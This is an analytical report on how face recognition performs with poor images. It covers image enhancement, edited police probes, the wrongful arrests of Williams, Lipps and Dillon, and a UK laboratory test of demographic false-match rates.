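The 0.04% figure is doubtful. It corresponds to one rejection in about 2,500 comparisons, and the paper does not give the number of comparisons. If the matching test was about as small as the quality test, a single rejection would be more than 1%. In that case 0.04 may be a fraction, meaning 4%, and the improvement would be about 70%, which is still large.

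The comparison with rival methods has a similar problem. MagFace scored 12.22% at classifying images as good or poor, where guessing would score about 50%. Reversing its answers would make it right about 88% of the time, so the team probably set it up incorrectly. The method description also mentions five facial points, while the discussion credits the results to 106.

The authors had an interest in a good result. Dubai Police funded the work, owns the footage and employs three of the eight authors. Four others work for theCircle, a software company whose staff designed the program and ran the experiments. The eighth, who led the research, is at the University of Bradford. The authors declare no competing interests. The footage is private, so outsiders can't easily check the numbers, although the authors offer anonymised data on request.

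Still, rejecting poor images makes sense for live cameras. A person walking past produces dozens of frames, so a system loses very little by skipping those with a turned head and waiting for a better one. The Homeland Security researchers also thought this was the most promising use for OFIQ. The Dubai results do not apply to a retrospective search with one picture, where refusing the image means that no search is run.

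### Software trained to cope with poor images

Developers can also train the recognition network itself to handle bad pictures. AdaFace, the best-known example, changes how much the network learns from each training picture. Researchers at Michigan State University published it in 2022.

In training, the network learns to place each picture's embedding close to a reference direction for the right person. ArcFace makes this harder by adding a margin, usually about 29 degrees, to the angle between the two. A picture 40 degrees from its reference has a cosine similarity of 0.77, but training treats it as if it were 69 degrees away, with a similarity of 0.36. The network therefore keeps moving the embeddings of pictures it already recognises closer to their reference, which produces a tight cluster for each person.

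This pressure can do harm when a training picture is so blurred that nobody could recognise the face, because the network can then reduce its error only by memorising something else, such as the hair or the background. AdaFace estimates the quality of each picture from the length of its embedding, as MagFace does. Among good pictures, it puts more weight on the difficult ones, because the network can learn from them. Among poor pictures, it puts more weight on the easy ones and mostly ignores the unrecognisable ones.

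The method is still in use. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (June 2026) uses an open model trained with it and describes that model as state of the art. Other researchers are still working on the idea. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026), for example, trains with margins that depend on image quality.

Such training lets recognition work on poorer images, but it still fails when the quality is low enough. In the blurred-mugshot experiment, AdaFace failed in the same way as ArcFace. Even the larger network that Luevano and colleagues tested ranked a wrong person first in almost three out of ten searches on the naturally small faces of TinyFace, although everyone searched for was in the gallery.

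### Why sharpening a face adds invented detail

An enhancement program turns a small, blurred face into a large, sharp one. To enlarge a face from 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total) to 112 by 112 (12,544), it has to estimate sixteen pixels for each one the camera recorded.

Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, and different originals can have the same average. Four pixels with brightness 90, 110, 90 and 110 average 100, and so do four with 20, 180, 20 and 180. The first set might be smooth skin and the second the edge of an eyebrow. The faces of a huge number of different people could shrink to the same 28-pixel image. Older methods of enlarging an image fill the gaps by blending, so the result stays visibly blurred. A neural network trained on sharp portraits instead generates one plausible face, and which face it generates depends on its training data.

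PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University published in 2020, searches the faces that a StyleGAN network can generate until it finds one that, when shrunk, matches the small picture it was given. When users gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned a white man. His face was a correct answer to the problem PULSE solves, because it shrinks to nearly the same pixels.

Detail invented by an enhancer affects a face search as much as real detail does. The recognition program computes its embedding from all 12,544 pixels, with no record of which ones the camera captured, so the similarity score partly measures how closely a gallery face resembles the detail the enhancer invented. Enhancement also removes the blur that would have lowered the score or warned a reviewer. A quality filter does not help, because it rates the enhanced image, and a sharpened face looks like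 a good portrait.

Enhancement can still raise accuracy. A recognition program trained mostly on clear faces may handle a blurred one badly and do better on a cleaned-up version, even though that version contains no new information about the person. But an agency would have to test this with its own software, on searches for people who are in the gallery and for people who are not.

Combining several frames of the same video is much safer, because each frame records new light from the real face and nothing in the result comes from anyone else's. Adding four well-aligned frames, each with about 100 photons per pixel, reduces the random variation from 10% to 5%.

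### Pasted features, lookalikes and sketches

Police have also altered probes by hand. Training slides and case records of the New York Police Department, most of them from the 2010s, describe detectives who edited a suspect's face until the software returned candidates:

- They replaced an open mouth with closed lips from a picture found by searching Google for a Black male model.
- They pasted open eyes over closed ones.
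- They copied one half of a face and mirrored it to make the other half.
- They used an image-editing tool to draw a left cheek and a whole chin that the original picture did not show.
- They merged photographs of two people who looked alike into one probe.

The department also used 3D modelling software to turn an angled face towards the viewer, filling in the hidden parts from the visible ones and from the proportions of an average face. Like AI sharpening, these edits add invented detail, but here a person chose it. A detective who has a suspect in mind could unintentionally make the edited face look more like that suspect.

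In April 2017 a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and the search found nothing useful. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police face recognition unit searched with clear photographs of Harrelson instead. Detectives picked a man from the candidate list, and police later arrested him for petty theft. In another case the unit used a picture of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault.

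The suspect can resemble Harrelson, and Harrelson can resemble a man in the gallery, without the suspect resembling that man. Suppose both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Each pair of embeddings is then about 66 degrees apart, so the suspect and the man in the gallery could be anywhere from 0 to 133 degrees apart, a similarity between 1 and −0.68. The search ranks people by how much they look like Harrelson, and its only information about the suspect comes from one detective's impression of a pixelated still.

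The photograph of Harrelson would also pass any quality test, which makes its candidate list look more trustworthy than the one from the real image. The only remaining check is to compare the chosen man with the original still, and people do little better than chance at matching a face that small.

New York's own tally for October 2011 to April 2017 lists 3,817 possible matches, 2,878 arrests and five people recorded as misidentified. It does not separate edited probes from unedited ones, so nobody can calculate how often the edited ones led to the wrong person. The count of five includes only the mistakes that someone noticed. *A Forensic Without the Science*, a 2022 report from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, lists manipulated images among the sources of error in US police searches and argues that the software and its users can compound each other's mistakes.

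Some police forces have searched with sketches. A sketch depends on the witness's memory and description and on the artist's interpretation, and the artist has to draw every feature, even those the witness did not notice. In 2013 Klum, Han, Jain and Klare used a commercial program to search a gallery of 10,000 photographs and looked at the top 200 candidates. The right person was among them for 4.1% of hand-drawn forensic sketches and 6.7% of composites, compared with the 2% expected from picking 200 faces at random.

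NIST had better results in 2014, when the best program searched a gallery of 640,000 and placed the right person in the top 50 for about 27% of sketches. But the artist drew those sketches while looking at the person's photograph, not from a witness's description. New York detectives also tried searching with sketches and concluded that they do not work.

The practice has continued in Britain. Staffordshire Police told the journalist Mark Wilding that it had searched with composite images, the computer-made successors of the photofit (*The rise of facial recognition policing*, 2026). An academic who helped develop the composite system told him that research into such searches was still under way and that the recognition rates were "very poor". Wilding does not report how many searches the force ran or whether any led to an arrest.

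Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group whose investigations unit employs Wilding, called the searches reckless and asked the government to halt the spread of police face recognition until stronger laws are in place. The recognition rates support the charge of recklessness. Most searches with a composite will fail to find the right person, but without a threshold they still return a list of faces, and the reviewer has only the composite to check them against.

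## Wrongful arrests in Detroit, Fargo and Jacksonville

US police have repeatedly arrested people suggested by a face search and later learned that they had the wrong person. Three of these cases have an unusually detailed public record. Robert Williams sued Detroit and settled in 2024, Angela Lipps is suing Fargo, North Dakota, and Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest for a crime in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Much of the record comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and none of the cases has gone to trial, so many details are allegations that the police have not accepted.

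### Robert Williams and the ninth candidate

In 2018 a security camera filmed a thief in a Shinola watch shop in Detroit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* shows a still from the video beside Williams's photograph and notes that people struggle to tell whether they show the same man. So the first problem was the image, which had too little detail to settle the question for anyone.

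Williams's driving licence photograph was the ninth of the 243 images on the candidate list. The software worked roughly as its designers intended. An analyst picked Williams, although the output gave no particular reason to choose him.

A detective then put Williams into a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but had not witnessed the theft. She chose Williams, but she was comparing the photographs with the same poor footage that had produced the candidate list. Neither the image nor the software required the detective to use this line-up, so the officers were responsible for the failure.

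A rough calculation shows how little a witness's line-up pick adds to a face recognition lead. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 leads from poor images point to the right person, and witnesses pick that person 60% of the time. They would then pick 60 guilty people. Suppose also that they pick an ordinary innocent suspect in 4% of line-ups, but the closest lookalike from a large gallery in 20%, the rate Argueta and colleagues measured with their largest gallery.

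| Innocent suspect in the line-up | Guilty people picked | Innocent people picked | Chance that a pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suspect | 60 | 36 | 63% |
| Lookalike found by a face search | 60 | 180 | 25% |

Only the 20% is a measured figure, but the direction doesn't depend on the others. A pick from a line-up is much weaker evidence when a computer chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* blames line-ups of this kind for every known wrongful arrest in Detroit that began with a face search. (The ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, represented Williams and now represents Dillon.)

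The detective used the result to get an arrest warrant. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* reports that Williams's lawyers alleged he misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application. It also reports that Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it. The police had had more than a year since the theft to look for other evidence.

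Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. The county prosecutor later dismissed the case. His lawyers complained that police and prosecutors withheld evidence despite repeated requests and court orders, according to WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition*.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Williams sued in April 2021. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, as ABC News reported in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and to adopt new rules for face searches and line-ups. The city did not admit liability. A federal judge closed the case on 28 June 2024 and kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the full rules, most of which address something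 that went wrong in Williams's case.

| Step | Williams's case | Detroit's rule now |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crime | Theft from a shop | Searches only for homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault and first-degree home invasion |
| Probe image | A poor still | The examiner describes its quality in writing and must refuse an unsuitable one |
| Candidate | An analyst picked the ninth image | A second examiner and a supervisor must also sign off |
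| Line-up | Followed directly from the search; the witness had only seen video | Police need independent evidence first, and the witness must have seen the suspect in person |
| Warrant | Search result and line-up | Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders |

These rules would have barred the police from running the search, because shoplifting is not on the list of crimes. They would also have barred the police from showing Williams's picture to the contractor.

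The line-up rules also bar police from using the photograph the search returned. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the pictures one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness that face recognition played a part. Breaking the face recognition rules is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal.

A report on the lead must accompany any warrant request. It must contain the original probe and any edited versions, a list of the features that make the probe unreliable, and a warning that every result is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database. Such a report would have made New York's edited probes much easier to challenge.

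The examiner must also record how many other pictures of the chosen person are in the database. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that the purpose is to show how many of them the search failed to return. This is a manual version of the test by Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues. If the database holds five pictures of a man and the search returned only one, the match is probably a chance resemblance.

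The weakest part of Detroit's directive is its check on image quality. It sets no minimum number of pixels between the eyes or any other measurement, so the decision depends on an examiner's judgement. The forensic analysts in the study by Bacci and colleagues reached conclusions from useless images. Detroit also allows searches only with still images, not with video. This limits surveillance but gives up much of the advantage that programs had in NIST's video tests.

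The requirement for independent evidence doesn't depend on anyone judging a face correctly. Even if the software returns the wrong person from a poor image and two examiners agree that he is a match, the police still have to find something else that connects him to the crime.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake card

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. In April and May 2025, bank cameras there filmed a woman who used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*.

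Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, used their own face recognition software to search with the photographs on fake cards that suspects had used. It returned a social media picture of Lipps. They passed her name to Fargo detectives, who assumed that the search had also used the bank footage. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted the mistake at a press conference in March 2026 (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that the face on a fake card may not be that of the person using it.

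The probe was therefore the wrong picture, whatever its quality. A card portrait normally shows a face from the front and in focus, so a quality filter would probably have accepted it. The software may not have made an error either. The match was correct if the fraudster had put a picture of Lipps on the card, although she was innocent, and false if the card showed somebody else. The public accounts do not include a similarity score or establish whose picture was on the card.

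The Fargo detectives had no comparison between Lipps and the woman in the bank. Lipps's lawyers say the two differ in build, facial features and tattoos, ABC News reported in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). But the charging documents stated that software had identified Lipps as the suspect in the surveillance videos. According to Zibolski, this was untrue, so anyone who relied on the documents was misled about what the police had searched with.

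Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She stayed in a Tennessee jail until late October while the courts there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, so Fargo's warrant may not be the only reason she was held that long. She then went to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

Lipps's lawyer found from bank records that she had been buying things in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and this led to her first police interview, according to Gall (2026). Prosecutors dropped the case, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. Lipps says that by then she had lost her home and her car. Checking where she had been would have cleared her in July, and better cameras or software would not have replaced that check.

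Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later Zibolski acknowledged errors, promised training and temporarily banned the use of other departments' face recognition. He apologised for the damage to public trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. West Fargo police said they had shared the lead at Fargo's request and lacked enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

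The Fargo Police Department's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), is dated 25 March, the day after the press conference. It describes the technology as a way to develop investigative leads.

Lipps sued the city and a detective in federal court in September 2026, as Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. She wants $10 million for false arrest, false imprisonment and malicious prosecution. Her lawyers do not accuse the detective of running the search himself. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would bar her from suing again on the same claims, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

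### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old commercial crabber, lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he has never been to Jacksonville Beach. His lawyers describe the investigation almost day by day in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

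The morning after the incident, an officer used a phone to take two pictures of a computer screen playing the restaurant's video. In them, the suspect's face shows little detail, is partly in shadow and is turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that the police used these pictures as the probe, rather than frames exported from the video. If so, the police made a poor image worse, because photographing a screen adds glare, distorts colours and loses resolution. A copy of the file would have preserved every recorded frame.

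The restaurant's manager told police that the man in the footage was a regular customer, so older recordings might have included better pictures of him, closer to the camera or facing it. The arrested man's lawyers say the investigating officer never looked for them. The officer also never asked for the restaurant's records of mobile orders, although the man in the footage had apparently ordered by phone.

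In December 2023 a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search on the images and emailed the officer, whose notes record a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That number is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that the two faces belong to the same man. The email apparently left out how many other candidates the search had returned and what they had scored. If it had listed another man at 92.8, the officer would have seen that the search barely distinguished the two men.

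The sheriff's office has access to FACES, a Florida system run from Pinellas County that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of that gallery would return about 38 images of the wrong person. The software could therefore have suggested Dillon without malfunctioning, and it was the sergeant who decided to call the result a match.

The officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

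In January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, first one at a time and then together. She wrote that she was 100% sure about Dillon's. His lawyers stress that she was busy that night and did not hear what the man said to the girl. But she had seen the man several times before, which should have made her a better witness than most, and she still picked the wrong person. Nobody showed the girl photographs.

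Then the investigation stopped for about six months. On 31 July 2024 the officer applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. According to Dillon's lawyers, the application left out most of the evidence in his favor.

| What the officer knew or had | In the warrant application? |
|---|---|
| The "93% match" | Yes |
| The manager's choice from the line-up | Yes, as a "sequential" line-up |
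| The images were poor | No |
| The suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon lived over 300 miles away | No |
| Number-plate cameras in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles over three days | No |
| Dillon's denial and his description of his scar | No |
| His department's policy that a search result is only a lead | No |

A judge who had known about the number-plate result, the distance and the manager's remark would have had three reasons to ask for more evidence. The number-plate result does not prove that Dillon was elsewhere, because such cameras miss some roads and he could have travelled in another car. The application left out all three facts and cited the manager's choice of the same man as the software, which made a single error look like two pieces of evidence.

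A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in custody and left the next day after borrowing money and pledging the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, but the complaint doesn't include their reason. Removing the arrest from his record took nearly another year.

Jacksonville Beach police declined to discuss the case beyond saying that the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff said that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, the evidence required for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas sheriff's office told ABC News, for *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026), that its results are never "matches", that its training makes this clear and that the officer had been wrong.

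Dillon sued in June 2026, asking for damages and a court order to change police policy. His amended complaint of 13 July no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but still lists the city, the investigating officer, the sergeant and the Jacksonville sheriff.

### Why the counts differ

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests from face recognition errors by March 2026. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen. A month later, Dillon's lawyers counted 15 known cases. They name 14 people, including Dillon, and the dates they give explain part of the difference between the counts. The table covers the 12 people for whom they give both the month of arrest and the month the case, or a lawsuit over it, became public.

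| Person | Police force behind the arrest | Arrested | Public | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Feb 2019 | Dec 2020 | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | Jul 2019 | Jul 2020 | 12 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Jan 2020 | Jun 2020 | 5 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | Jun 2021 | Apr 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | Aug 2021 | Jan 2025 | 41 |
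| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | Mar 2022 | Feb 2023 | 11 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Louisiana | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Feb 2023 | Aug 2023 | 6 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | Oct 2024 | Jan 2026 | 15 |
| Trevis Williams | New York | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | 4 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo | Jul 2025 | Mar 2026 | 8 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | 6 |

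Half of these cases took 11 months or more to become public, so any count is out of date when it appears. The cases of Kimberlee Williams and Jalil Richardson both came out after the Federation's cut-off. Richardson, a North Carolina man, spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a wrong search result in a car theft case.

But timing can't fully explain the difference, because 11 of the people in the table were already publicly known by the end of March. The Federation may have used a stricter definition or missed some cases, and "at least nine" is consistent with both.

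The list from Dillon's lawyers also omits two people. One is a homeless man whom Miami police wrongly arrested in 2023 after a search with Clearview software, a case mentioned in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The other is Mr Perryman, whose lawsuit over an arrest in Minnesota, filed by the ACLU of Minnesota (2023), includes staff who ran face recognition software among the defendants. If both belong on the list, it should have at least 16 people.

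The Jacksonville case may never be settled. In 2015 detectives there ran a poor photograph through FACES while investigating a $50 crack cocaine sale. The software reported low confidence, but an analyst sent officers Willie Allen Lynch's photograph and criminal history, identifying him as the probable seller. Lynch has always said that the match was false. His supporters argue that the courts did not give him enough information about the search to challenge it properly. Some counts of wrongful arrests include him, but more cautious ones do not.

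The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown, mainly because a case can be counted only if the arrested person finds out that a face search took place. Dillon could trace his arrest to a face search because the warrant application mentioned it. A police report that mentions only a witness's choice from a line-up would hide the search. People whose charges are dropped quickly may never ask why the police suspected them, and an innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail is not counted.

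Nobody publishes a national total of searches either, so no one can calculate an error rate. Detroit is a partial exception, since its police must give their civilian board weekly figures for searches run, leads produced and searches that produced no leads. The fifteen known mistakes could be almost all of the mistakes made or a small fraction of them. The Federation reports that about 10% of US police departments use the technology. At least 196 agencies could use FACES in 2022, and roughly 580 agencies and subdivisions can open the photograph database that Detroit police search, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

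### What the cases can show about race

The Federation describes the people in its nine cases as mostly Black, and the ACLU notes that everyone in the known Detroit cases was Black. But Lipps is white, and police mistook Dillon for the white man in the McDonald's video, so the errors are not confined to one group.

NIST measured higher false match rates for Black faces in many programs, and this is one likely cause of the imbalance. Black people may also appear more often in mugshot galleries and in searches, and either would expose them to more false matches even if the software were equally accurate for all faces. The published cases don't show how much each cause contributes, because nobody has the number of searches by race.

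More than three-quarters of Detroit's residents are Black. If wrongful arrests fell on residents at random, there would be a nearly 50% chance that all three of the city's cases above would involve Black people. The Detroit cases alone are therefore weak evidence of bias in the software. The laboratory and NIST results are much stronger evidence, and the arrests are consistent with them.

### The police defence

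Police argue that the technology solves crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. The usual American example is New York's 2,878 arrests in the early years of its use there, and the Federation adds that in 2023 the FBI and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children identified or arrested 68 suspected traffickers. These benefits are probably real, especially in cases where the only evidence is a face. But the New York total counts arrests, not convictions, and does not show how many suspects the police would have found anyway. It also can't justify failing to check a lead, because checking takes the police very little effort if the lead is right.

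Another defence is that the wrongful arrests broke existing rules, so individual officers are at fault. Dillon's case supports this best. Jacksonville Beach had had a written policy since April 2022 that search results were "strictly investigative leads", and the Pinellas sheriff's office says that liability rests solely with any officer who treated one as enough for an arrest. The defence fails for Williams because Detroit had no policy to break. In Fargo, by the chief's own account, the problem was partly department-wide, because detectives were using other forces' results without knowing which pictures had been searched.

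Even the Jacksonville Beach policy, which required officers to make their own decision about identity, did not explain what counted as confirmation, how to judge an image or whether a line-up was enough, according to Dillon's lawyers. An officer could have believed that the manager's choice satisfied it. The sergeant who reported a "93% match" worked for the sheriff's office, not the town's police, so the false match had already passed through one agency before the investigating officer made his own mistake.

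Reporting on other arrests also suggests a wider pattern. The Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests in 2025 and found that police had skipped at least one basic investigative step in each, according to a summary in *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Police had not independently tied any of the eight people to the crime. Dillon's lawyers add that in more than half of their 15 cases, a witness viewing a line-up picked the person the software had wrongly identified.

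Officers skipped checks in all eight wrongful arrests, which is strong evidence that human review does not reliably catch the software's errors. The newspaper's sample can't show how often officers skip checks, because it includes only arrests that turned out to be wrong. It leaves out cases where a detective checked an alibi and dropped the suspect, and cases where officers skipped checks but arrested a guilty person.

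In its settlement, Detroit's police department agreed to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face recognition lead, whether or not the suspect was guilty. For each case, the auditors must record whether police used a line-up and what independent evidence they had. The department must notify the prosecutor of any case with no independent evidence. The share of such cases in the audit would show how often police made an arrest or obtained a warrant without properly checking the lead.

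## Searches of the UK Police National Database

All UK police forces can search the same national gallery with the same software, so a single test or inspection can reveal much more than Detroit's audit, which will cover the cases of one city force. The gallery is part of the Police National Database, an intelligence system that the government created after the 2002 murders of two schoolgirls in Soham exposed how little information forces shared.

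### How a search runs

The database went live in 2011, and the Home Office added face search two years later with little outside input. According to Wilding, Alastair MacGregor, then the biometrics commissioner, learned at a meeting of police chiefs that forces had already uploaded 12 million custody photographs and that face search had started five days earlier. MacGregor's remit covered only DNA and fingerprints.

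Forces have uploaded over 19 million custody photographs, of which the software can search about 16 million, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). Many are repeat photographs of the same people, so nobody knows how many individuals the gallery contains.

An investigator usually starts with a still from a security camera or a phone, although one force has also searched with photofit-style composites. A trained user uploads the picture, which should ideally show the face from the front and be no larger than 500 kilobytes. Software from the German company Cognitec compares it with the gallery and returns up to 50 results. The user reviews them and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to check it again and look for other evidence. A user can submit 50 pictures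 at once, which can produce 2,500 results to review.

Some results are easy to reject. The Commissioner gives the example of a search for an older, bald white man that returns a young Black woman with a full head of hair.

The Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the database in 2023–24, Greater Manchester Police 5,290, Police Scotland 3,813 and South Wales Police 1,727. UK forces ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the police inspectorate. The number of searches was 15% higher than in 2024.

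The inspectorate had encouraged the growth. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search with any available image before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Following this advice probably adds many searches with images that investigators would otherwise have judged too poor to use.

### The laboratory's test

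The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published on 4 December 2025, describes a test of Cognitec 5.5, the version the police use. The laboratory used photographs of the same 401 volunteers who had walked past live cameras for its Corsight test. Most were actors and extras, and the youngest were police cadets. The gallery was about 180,000 London custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups, which were Asian, Black and white women and men.

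The probe images were posed portraits, pictures taken with a phone or an ordinary camera, and selfies. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the gallery and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches.

All these pictures were of good quality. The photographers retook any blurred phone picture, and the pupils were about 200 pixels apart in every probe, far more than in most surveillance camera stills. The results therefore show how the software performs on different groups with good images.

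The next table shows the share of volunteers found when they were in the gallery, followed by the false positive identification rate (FPIR) overall and by group.

| Threshold | Found | FPIR, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
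| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The best-known result became the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, meaning that about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned somebody else. The figure comes from only 60 women, and the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 points gives a likely range of roughly 5% to 15%. The rate is about 100 times that for white women, and although this ratio is very uncertain because the white women's rate rests on approximately one false positive, the gap is well beyond what chance would explain.

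Age mattered too. At the same threshold the FPIR was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, but the software then missed 17% of Black men, 9.5% of white men and 1% of Asian men. At 0.8 it missed between 0.4% and 1.4% of every group. The police therefore have to choose which error to accept, and the groups most affected differ between settings.

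### Who ends up on the list

A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, not the person in the probe, who may well be the culprit. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would be wrongly matched if the probes followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into the number of wrong top candidates in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery.

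| Group | Share of arrests | Wrong top candidates, no threshold | Wrong top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 470 | 38 |
| Asian men | 7% | 190 | 35 |
| White women | 13% | 160 | 18 |
| Black men | 9% | 100 | 21 |
| Black women | 1% | 40 | 12 |
| Asian women | 1% | 40 | 5 |

With the threshold, every group appears on far fewer lists, but the remaining errors are distributed less evenly. Asian men appear almost as often as white men, although police arrest almost ten times as many white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probes can have a larger effect than bias in the software, which fits the column without a threshold but fits the last column poorly.

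The police gallery is also nearly 90 times as large as the test gallery and holds far more white men. If its 16 million searchable photographs had the same demographic mix as arrests, it would hold about five times as many photographs of Black women as the test gallery and 39 times as many of Asian men. By the formula for gallery size, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.8 would then rise from 9.9% to about 43% for Black women and from 5.3% to about 88% for Asian men.

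These figures are rough and probably too high. False positives cluster on certain people, the gallery contains many duplicates, and the 5.3% comes from only 45 men. Cognitec's software may also adjust its scores for gallery size. The same calculation can't be done for white men at a threshold of 0.8, because the test recorded no false positives for them, but at 0.75 it raises their rate from 1.6% to nearly 100%. The laboratory's percentages are useful for comparing groups in a balanced gallery, but they do not show how often a police search returns a wrong face. In practice, the worst-affected group could be Asian men.

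### The argument over the threshold

The Home Office has not said publicly which threshold the police use, but it is probably 0.8 or lower. In *Summary* (2025), published with the test, the Home Office stated that the police setting returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, 0.85 falls short of that rate and 0.8 just about reaches it. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office described these gaps as a higher chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

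The 99% figure also comes from tests on clear portraits, and nobody has published a test of this software on the camera stills that police usually search with.

Some of the risk was known years before the Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023. In 2017 Paul Wiles, MacGregor's successor, warned that the uneven quality of custody photographs could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", as Wilding reports. NIST included Cognitec in its 2019 study of demographic differences, and the program then used in the police database ranked 20th of 203 for accuracy.

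By the time the results came out, the police already knew the system was biased. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use it anyway, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that this was disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

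The forces' complaint is partly justified. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removes more than nine in ten false positives and loses only 1.6% of the people who should be found. Pangelinan and colleagues found a much larger loss with blurred mugshots, and the loss would also be much larger with camera stills, so the police would miss some real suspects at a stricter setting.

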